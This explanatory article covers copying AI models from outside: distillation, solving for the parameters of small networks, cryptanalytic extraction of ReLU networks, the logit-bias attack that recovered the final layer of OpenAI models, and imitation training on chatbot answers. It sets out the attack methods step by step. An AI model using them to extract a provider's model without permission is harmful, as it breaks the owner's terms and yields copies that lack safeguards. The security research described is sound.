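# Copying AI models through public APIs, demonstrations and documentation

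## What it means to copy a model from the outside

Model extraction means querying an AI model to learn its parameters or reproduce its behaviour, without access to its files. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps them on its own servers. Customers' programs send requests through an API (application programming interface), and the company's server returns the model's output. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a post on the cleverhans blog by researchers in machine-learning security, describes the typical setting as one where the attacker can send inputs and observe predictions but cannot see the model's internals. The post treats a model that runs on a phone as the same case.

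*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to use a model that was expensive to train. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a local copy on which to prepare an attack against the original, for instance by searching for inputs that fool it. The thief only needs a copy that does the job well, but the attacker needs one that makes the same mistakes as the original, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from this difference.

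### What the model computes and what an outsider receives

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them or more. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

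The software then picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The model therefore produces 500 complete sets of probabilities for a 500-token answer, but someone who reads the answer sees only the 500 tokens that were picked.

How much of the rest leaves the server is up to the provider. For classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes, Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of access:

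- the winning label alone
- the winning label and its score
- the labels and scores of the *k* most likely classes
- the scores of all classes
- the raw logits of all classes

OpenAI's API has offered language-model customers roughly the middle level. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how to request the log-probability of each output token (the logarithm of its probability, so 0 means certainty) and of up to five alternatives. In *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a reference page for the company's Java software kit, the number of alternatives is 20. Availability depends on the model. Users in a developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quoted an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though one user got some from GPT-5.1.

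Every customer gets the model's written answer, or a refusal. Many also get tool calls, which are structured requests for the customer's own software to do something. In one example from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls get_weather, receives "20°C, sunny" and writes a sentence from it. When the tool operates a computer, the call can be a click at given coordinates, a scroll or a string to type, according to OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response*. A customer who logs all of this has most of the model's trajectory, the full record of how it went about a task.

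The part most likely to be missing is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many current models write before they answer. Anthropic returns either a summary of it or an empty field, and OpenAI also offers a summary in place of the raw text, according to its *Reasoning models*. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can expose the full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers should handle it for the company's own open-weight model.

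Someone without an account may still have a filmed demonstration, a product manual or a research paper. These contain few of the model's outputs, but a good paper can explain how the system was built, which API replies don't state directly.

### Three standards for a copy

The strictest standard for a copy is that its parameters equal the original's. Queries cannot establish this, even in principle, for the common kinds of neural network, because different parameters can produce the same outputs. For example, ReLU networks use a popular function that passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying an internal unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c \neq 1$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define three weaker goals, with $O$ for the original model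 and $\hat{O}$ for the copy.

*Functional equivalence* requires the same output on every possible input: $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for all $x$.

*Fidelity* is agreement with the original on inputs drawn from some chosen distribution $D_F$. When the outputs are labels, it is the probability that the two models pick the same one:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_F}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = \arg\max O(x)\right]$$

*Task accuracy* ignores the original and compares the copy with the truth. It is the probability that the copy's label equals the correct label $y$:

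$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y\right]$$

A small spam filter shows how much the last two can differ. Suppose the filter labels ten test emails as spam or not spam and gets only emails 9 and 10 wrong. Three people each build a copy.

| Model | Errs on | Correct labels | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | emails 9 and 10 | 8 of 10 | – |
| Copy A | emails 1 and 2 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
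| Copy B | emails 9 and 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Copy C | none | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Copy A has the same accuracy as the original but disagrees with it on four emails out of ten. Copy C is the best filter, but it has lower fidelity than Copy B because it doesn't repeat the original's mistakes. C is the better choice for a firm that wants a working filter, while a spammer who wants to know which messages will get past the original needs B. B's perfect fidelity score covers only ten emails, so it does not establish functional equivalence.

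In experiments, copies have reached high task accuracy with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, to 97.36% accuracy. They then took the role of an attacker who had the same training images but none of the labels. Using 250 queries to the original and a method that also learns from unlabelled images, they trained a copy that reached 95.82%.

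Fidelity was harder to achieve. In another test, on small pictures of clothing, the team trained copies on labels from the original and measured how often the two agreed. Agreement on test images averaged 93.4%. When the copy also started from the same random parameters as the original and saw its data in the same order, agreement rose only to 93.7%, and on inputs of pure random noise it was 65.7%. The original was about 90% accurate, and any two models with that accuracy must agree on at least 80% of inputs, even if neither copied the other. The exact ceiling is specific to one dataset and one small network, but its cause, randomness in training that the adversary cannot fully reproduce, is more general.

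Functional equivalence can be infeasible to achieve. The same paper constructs networks that output zero almost everywhere, so an adversary has to find by chance the few inputs that give a nonzero output. With 8-bit image pixels, such a network with a layer of only 30 units can require on the order of $256^{10}$ queries, about $10^{24}$. These networks are deliberate worst cases, and ordinary ones may be far easier to copy, but anyone who claims an efficient and exact extraction has to assume something about the model that rules out such cases.

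These definitions come from work on classifiers and fit language models imperfectly. Two written answers can have the same meaning without sharing a sentence, so deciding whether two outputs are "the same" requires some measure of similarity. Jagielski and colleagues counted only matching labels and left other measures to later work.

### Distillation: what the probabilities teach

The most common way to copy a model is to train a new one on its outputs. The standard account of this technique is *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The researchers, then at Google, developed it for compression rather than theft. They wanted to turn a large model, or a group of models whose predictions they averaged, into a small one that was cheap enough to serve to many users. The large model is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student.

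The main observation in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" is that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers carry information in their relative sizes. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The paper calls the probabilities produced by the teacher, the model being copied, "soft targets", while a hard target is the correct label alone.

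For example, a teacher model might sort photographs into dog, wolf and truck. For a photograph of a husky, it computes logits of 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and −1 for truck. A student model, partway through training, gives the same photograph probabilities of 0.88 for dog and 0.06 each for wolf and truck.

| | Dog | Wolf | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's current probabilities | 0.880 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
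| Target if only the label is known | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting push on the student's logits | +0.120 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| Target if the probabilities are known | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Resulting push on the student's logits | −0.001 | +0.059 | −0.058 |

The push is the target minus the student's current probability, and ordinary training moves each logit in that direction. From the label, the student learns that this is a dog, and training lowers the wolf and truck logits by the same amount. From the probabilities, it learns that its "dog" score was already about right and that a husky looks much like a wolf but hardly like a truck. A second photograph shows a dog in the back of a pickup, and the teacher's logits for it are 5, −1 and 3. The label is again "dog", so a student trained on labels gets the same target for both photographs, while a student trained on probabilities gets a different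 target for each.

There is a practical difficulty. A good teacher is often so confident that the informative probabilities are close to zero and barely affect training. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) puts the consequence plainly: the soft targets begin to look like hard ones, and the method loses its point. Hinton and colleagues deal with this by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

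$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the usual softmax. At $T = 4$ the teacher's probabilities for the husky become 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, which raises truck from 0.2% to 12.2%. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to $T = 1$ afterwards. An outsider who receives the full probabilities can apply the temperature without the provider's help by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. Jagielski and colleagues did this with $T = 1.5$ in one of their attacks.

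When the correct labels are available too, the student learns from both. With $q$ for the student's probabilities, $y$ for the correct label and $\alpha$ for a weight between 0 and 1, the loss that training minimises is

$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, H\left(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\, H\left(y, q^{(1)}\right), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives little probability to what the target favours. The factor $T^2$ keeps the labels from dominating training, because raising the temperature scales the soft term's effect on the parameters by about $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels than on the soft targets. At very high temperatures, minimising the soft term amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits.

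"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one that learned from labels alone made 146. When the small network was also trained on the large one's soft targets at $T = 20$, it made 74. Another experiment removed every example of the digit 3 from the small network's training data. After a single parameter was adjusted (the network's built-in bias against answering "3"), it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about what a 3 looks like came from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

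For a language model, predicting each token is a classification of this kind, with the whole vocabulary as the list of classes. An outsider who receives only text gets one hard target per token, which is much less information than the teacher computed. In recent disputes, "distillation" usually covers this text-only version as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines the term as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one.

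### Where a teacher's outputs enter training

Developers build a modern language model in stages. The first stage produces a *base model*, which learns to predict the next token across a huge body of general text. It picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of skill, but because it is trained to continue text, it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the base model further on example answers. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. People or another model can write the examples, and this is the simplest stage at which to add a teacher's outputs to the training data.

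In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task and each attempt is scored, for example by a program that checks the answer or another model that judges it. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, this stage can improve it without example answers from a teacher.

### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

The mathematics of distillation is the same whoever owns the teacher model. Companies regularly distil their own models, and Anthropic describes the practice as a routine way to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

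Customers may also train on a provider's outputs within limits set by contract. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that customers own what the company's model, Claude, writes for them. They may use it to train tools, such as sentiment classifiers or summarisers, that do not compete with Anthropic's models. They may not use it to train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text, or help a third party to do so. Anthropic's stated reasons are partly commercial and partly about safety, since a model trained on Claude's outputs lacks Claude's safeguards and Anthropic cannot monitor its use.

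But the same page also prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which, read literally, describes how one would train the sentiment classifier it allows. The deciding factor seems to be whether the result competes with Anthropic. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2025 and found that they vary substantially in how strict they are.

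Unauthorised distillation is distillation that violates the terms set by the teacher's owner. Companies also call it a "distillation attack" or, as in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), "adversarial distillation". Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of it in February 2026. The training code may be identical to what a company runs on its own models, but the owner has not given permission, and the data is often collected differently.

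### The routes to a copy

An outsider can *solve for parameters* by treating the API's numerical outputs as equations in which the model's weights are the unknowns. This method requires precise outputs, and it is the only one intended to produce a functionally equivalent copy.

A copier can also *train on outputs*, which may be probabilities, written answers, reasoning or whole trajectories. This usually produces an imitation model, which its maker can judge by fidelity or by task accuracy. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) classifies attempts to reproduce what a model does as functionality extraction, and distinguishes them from attacks that recover a model's training data or prompts.

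The remaining route is to *rebuild from descriptions*, which means using a paper, a demonstration or a product's leaked instructions to build something that works the same way. This may take no queries, and the rebuilt system need not share any parameters or training examples with the original.

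## Recovering a model's parameters from its numerical outputs

A customer who knows the form of a model's calculation may be able to solve for its parameters, given enough numerical outputs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this to models hosted on commercial prediction services.

### Solving for a small model

One of their targets was logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and turns the total into a probability:

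$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot x+b))}$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can compute the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equal $w\cdot x+b$ exactly, so each query gives one linear equation in $w$ and $b$. A model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights and one bias, so $d+1$ random queries are very likely to determine all of them.

For example, suppose a model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. An outsider who knows none of these numbers sends three queries:

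| Query | Returned probability | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 = 2.5 - 0.5 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 = -0.5 - 0.5 = -1$ |

The copy is functionally equivalent, but recovering it depends on how much detail the service returns. If the service rounded its outputs to one decimal place (0.6, 0.9 and 0.4), the same arithmetic would give weights of about 1.79 and −0.81. If it returned only "yes" or "no", the outsider could not tell this model from one with weights of 4 and −2 and a bias of 1, which gives the same label on every input.

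Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then attacked them as an outsider would. Copying two logistic models on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the longer attack lasted about two and a half minutes. The BigML models were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of branching tests and have no equation to solve. The team used the confidence values to recognise which path an input had taken, and mapped the trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. When the team used labels alone, its copies matched the originals on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

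### Finding where a network changes slope

The parameters of a neural network with hidden layers are harder to recover because its output is not one simple formula. But a ReLU network is linear as long as no hidden unit switches between passing on its weighted sum and outputting zero. Its output along a straight line through the input space is therefore a chain of straight segments, with a corner wherever a unit switches.

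In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these corners, which they call critical points, to recover the weights. They compared the problem to breaking a cipher by choosing messages, seeing them encrypted and working out the key.

Suppose one unit in a network with a single hidden layer contributes $3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2+1)$ to the output. This unit switches at the point (1, 1), where the expression in brackets is zero. An outsider who has found that point can take a tiny step $\epsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$, take the opposite step, and compute

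$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

For anything linear this is zero, so all the units that don't switch at (1, 1) drop out. Only the change of slope from the switching unit remains:

| Direction of the step | Result |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 3 |
| $x_2$ alone | 6 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 3 |

The weight on $x_2$ is therefore twice as large as the weight on $x_1$. The joint step would have given 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs and are proportional to (1, −2). The unit's sum is zero at (1, 1), which determines the bias on the same scale. The outsider doesn't need to learn the factor of 3 separately, because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the network's output.

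To find the corners, the attacker picks a random line and measures the slope at two points on it. If the slopes differ, there is a corner between the two points, and the attacker keeps halving the interval to isolate it.

Weights of (1, −2) and (−1, 2) put the corner in the same place, so the attacker must still find out on which side the unit is active. In a network whose layers get narrower, the attacker can construct inputs that push this unit up or down without changing the others in its layer. The unit is off in the direction where the output stays the same. For networks in general, the 2020 attack needed an exponential amount of computation.

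After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs, treat them as the inputs to a smaller network, and repeat the procedure. Deeper layers are harder to recover. On average, half the units in a layer output zero for a given input, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to merge partial results from several corners of the same unit. Errors also grow with depth. In the 2020 experiments, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits in the layers recovered so far.

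They reported these results, where the error is their figure for the largest difference between the outputs of the original and the copy:

| Hidden layers (units in each) | Parameters | Queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (32) | 25,120 | about 600,000 | $2^{-27.4}$ |
| 1 (128) | 100,480 | about 3 million | $2^{-24.7}$ |
| 2 (10, 10) | 210 | about 66,000 | $2^{-38.0}$ |
| 2 (40, 20) | 4,020 | about 370,000 | $2^{-40.4}$ |
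| 3 (20, 10, 10) | 1,110 | about 230,000 | $2^{-23.4}$ |

An error of $2^{-24.7}$ is about 0.00000004. These copies are far better than those made by training on a model's outputs. However, the attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as input and receives the raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

### What size of network is now within reach

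The exponential-time search for signs looked like the main obstacle to extracting larger networks. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced it with polynomial-time methods. They reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, about 1.2 million parameters. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment tested only the recovery of signs and assumed that the attacker had already recovered the size of every weight.

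Recovering the sizes was the harder step, and earlier attacks had generally stalled after the third hidden layer. Liu and colleagues found two causes: the equations at deeper layers often contained too little information to determine the weights, and corners from later layers could be mistaken for corners of the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they ran the whole attack from queries alone on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each.

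On a network of this shape for MNIST digits, with about 6,800 parameters, the attack took roughly 300 million queries and under two hours on a desktop processor. It recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output. The missing weights were in the deeper layers, where they affect many inputs, so the copy had all the weights it needed on only 75% of the input region. A version for small colour photographs, with about 25,000 parameters, took over 900 million queries and reached 73%. When the team doubled the width to 16 units, the attack stopped at the seventh layer. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The 100,480-parameter network of 2020 had a single hidden layer, and almost all its weights were attached directly to inputs the attacker controlled.

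Other researchers have tried to do the same with labels alone. The attacker looks for inputs where two labels tie. In a ReLU network, these inputs form a boundary made of flat pieces. The boundary bends where a hidden unit switches on or off, and the bends reveal the weights much as the corners do. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* and reported that a network of 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core. Their method still needed exponential work to find the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) offered a polynomial method. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this method is always polynomial, arguing that units active on almost every input become exponentially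 harder to recover with depth.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, note that experiments with the polynomial attack on trained networks found the signs by reading the target's internal states. They claim the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks without access to those states. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies gave the same label as the target on over 98% of 100,000 inputs. The inputs were random numbers rather than images, so this figure is weak evidence of agreement on real pictures.

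Newer attacks also require less knowledge of the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guesses the width of a layer and raises the guess one unit at a time. If the guess is three too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image.

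Deep layers are still hard to recover, even for an attacker with access to the model's internals. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave their attack the target's gradients, hidden values and parameters. On their largest ReLU network, it recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer. It recovered 51 to 57 when they switched the network to Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the polynomial-time attacks as limited to relatively small or simple networks, typically with 64-bit arithmetic.

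These attacks do not work on commercial language models, for reasons that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model takes tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount. It typically uses activation functions other than ReLU, along with components such as attention that the attacks cannot handle. It is also orders of magnitude larger, and its API returns numbers of limited precision.

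### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues started from the other end. The last step in a typical language model is a plain matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the text into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and a matrix $W$ turns this into one logit per token:

$$z = Wh$$

The hidden dimension, $d$, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, $d$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The model's 32,000 logits can't vary independently, because 4,096 numbers determine all of them.

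A vocabulary of five words and a hidden dimension of two are enough to show what follows from this. The outsider sees only the last three columns of this table:

| Word | Row of $W$ | Prompt A, $h=(1,2)$ | Prompt B, $h=(3,1)$ | Prompt C, $h=(-1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| on | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| mat | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

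In every row, C equals twice A minus B, so the third prompt adds no new direction, and further prompts would not add one either. The number of independent columns, or rank, is two, which is the hidden dimension.

With real outputs, rounding errors make dependent columns look slightly independent. Singular value decomposition deals with this by factoring the stacked outputs $Q$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$. The entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. For the table, they are 12.8, 6.0 and 0. For a real model, the attacker collects more than $d$ outputs and looks for where the singular values drop sharply to almost zero.

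The same factorisation recovers the layer itself, up to a linear transformation. In the example, columns A and B already form a 5 × 2 matrix, and it equals $W$ multiplied by

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The outsider cannot remove $G$, because a model with the matrix $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}h$ would produce identical logits for every prompt. In the general case, $U\Sigma$ is $W$ multiplied on the right by an unknown $d\times d$ matrix, which takes the place of $G$.

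Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models. Their estimate of the hidden dimension was off by at most one for five of the models. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 and concluded that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Getting the logits out of a commercial API

No commercial API that the team knew of returned full logits. But OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and had a setting called logit bias, which let customers add a number to the logits of tokens they chose. Developers use it to encourage or block particular words. An attacker can use it to push any token into the top five and read its log-probability.

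Take prompt A, where "mat" has the highest logit, 5, and "on" has the lowest, −1. With a bias of 10, the logit of "on" becomes 9. The API returns log-probabilities, which equal the logits minus some constant, so the difference between the two reported values is still 4. Subtracting the bias of 10 gives −6, the true gap between "on" and "mat". In general, with $y$ for the reported log-probabilities, $B$ for the bias and $R$ for the top token:

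$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query reveals four gaps this way, because the reference token takes one of the five places, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension $d$ can save money by reading slightly more than $d$ logits per prompt instead of all of them.

OpenAI gave permission for a test on five of its models:

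| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost to find it | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The company confirmed all five dimensions and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the team aligned the recovered layer with the real one using the best-fitting $G$, and the remaining root-mean-square error was at most 0.0007.

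Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the measurement. The guess is reasonable, but it assumes about 500 corrupted outputs that they did not identify. They also inferred that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, based on the size of other models with that dimension, but the evidence for this is even weaker.

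The two teams also disagree about how much the leak matters. Finlayson and colleagues considered it mostly useful, since customers could use output patterns to check which model a provider is running, and they saw no need for providers to change their APIs. They did find that the leak helps a copier reconstruct the full probabilities for a new prompt. After someone has mapped the space of possible outputs, this takes about 800 queries instead of 25,000. Full probabilities are richer training data for a student model than text.

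### Why one layer is not a working copy

The recovered layer turns hidden vectors into scores, but the outsider cannot compute the hidden vector for a new prompt without all the other layers. In the five-word example, the outsider can reconstruct the column for prompt C only after seeing part of that column. For LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2%.

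The method doesn't extend to the next layer down either, because it relies on the last step being linear. The team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that a single nonlinear step breaks it. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this. They suggested that an attacker might be able to determine $G$ for models that store weights in 4 or 8 bits, since very few choices of $G$ would give every weight an allowed value, but finding one is intractable in general. Finlayson and colleagues add that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model.

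### What providers changed and what remains possible

According to the blog post, the team notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to combine log-probabilities with logit bias in one query. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

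Limiting the combination raises the cost but does not rule the attack out. With logit bias alone, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks it over the previous favourite. For prompt A, "sat" overtakes "mat" once its bias passes 2, so the gap between them is 2. Carlini and colleagues measured how much each kind of access is worth:

| What the API allows | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
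|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Logit bias of 0 or −1 and one log-probability | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Logit bias only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing logit bias is a stronger measure. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers full outputs without it, though Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might leak the same information. It also takes away a tool that developers use legitimately. Letting developers submit a list of forbidden tokens instead would preserve some of those uses and still stop the attack.

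A provider that returns only text withholds the numbers needed to solve for the last layer. But customers pay for the text, and anyone can train a model on it to do similar work without recovering any of the original's parameters. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their kind of attack adds much to the threat that distillation already poses.

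## Training an imitation on a model's written answers

Training an imitation model on text takes far less mathematics than solving for parameters, and it works through any chat window.

### From prompts to a student

The copier first decides what to ask the model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local imitation, which covers one task, from broad imitation, which aims to copy everything the original model can do. For a single task, the copier may already have suitable inputs, such as tweets for a sentiment classifier. Broad imitation needs a much more varied set. A language model can write new prompts based on a few human examples, or the copier can collect conversations with the model that users have posted online, which requires no queries.

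The next step is to send the prompts, store each one with its answer and remove the bad examples. Gudibande and colleagues started with about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared on the website ShareGPT. They kept about 50,000 after removing repeated questions and non-English conversations.

The copier then fine-tunes a base model on these pairs. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_J$, the loss is

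$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's probability for the next token. Suppose the teacher answers a question about the capital of France with "It is Paris", and the student gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The loss is $-\log(0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8)$, or about 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.33. The formula takes no account of whether the answer is true. If the teacher had written "Lyon", training would have pushed the student towards "Lyon" just as hard.

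Finally, the copier compares the student with the teacher on prompts that were not in the training data. For a classifier, the copier measures accuracy and agreement with the teacher. For a chatbot, people or another model can judge which of two answers is better, or the copier can use benchmarks with answers that a program can check.

### One answer in place of a distribution

It isn't obvious that a student can learn well from text without the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, studied this for machine translation, where they wanted to compress a large model into a small one. Ideally, the student would match the probability $q(t \mid x)$ that the teacher gives to every complete translation $t$ of a sentence $x$:

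$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t} q(t \mid x) \log p_\theta(t \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 words. Kim and Rush replaced the whole distribution with one translation $\hat{t}$, which reduces the loss to

$$L_{\text{seq}} \approx -\log p_\theta(\hat{t} \mid x)$$

This is the next-token loss from above, applied to the teacher's text. They found $\hat{t}$ with beam search, which builds a translation word by word while keeping several of the most probable partial versions. The result approximates the teacher's most probable translation. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the method as ordinary distillation over whole sentences with the temperature approaching zero.

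A chatbot's answer is usually a random draw instead. Kim and Rush point out that random draws are also a valid way to estimate the sum, because the sum equals the average of $-\log p_\theta(t \mid x)$ over answers drawn from the teacher. Suppose a teacher translates a greeting as "Hello" 60% of the time, "Hi" 30% and "Good day" 10%. If a student is trained on random draws rather than only the most probable answer, "Hello", its training data includes all three translations, and in the right proportions given enough examples.

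Kim and Rush measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human one. These are their English–German results:

| Model | Parameters | BLEU, taking the top word each time | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, human translations only | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, human translations and the teacher's word probabilities | 84 million | 15.4 | 17.7 |
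| Student, the teacher's translations | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 |

Training on the teacher's text alone worked better here than training on its word-by-word probabilities, though the two did about equally well on a smaller Thai–English dataset. This is surprising because the teacher's top translation accounted for only about 1.3% of its probability. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better when it concentrates on the teacher's most likely outputs instead of using parameters to model the rest. Consistent with this, the student's top translation rose from 0.9% of its probability to 16.9%. The student also became much worse at predicting the words in human translations even as its own translations improved, so it learned to translate without learning the teacher's distribution.

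### Copying classifiers, even with nonsense

Kim and Rush owned their teacher and had its training sentences, but Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested whether an outsider with neither could copy a model. They sent an image classifier random pictures from a different source than its training data, and trained a "knockoff" on its predictions. The knockoff was a good copy even when its architecture differed from the original's. They also made what they considered a reasonable copy of a popular commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

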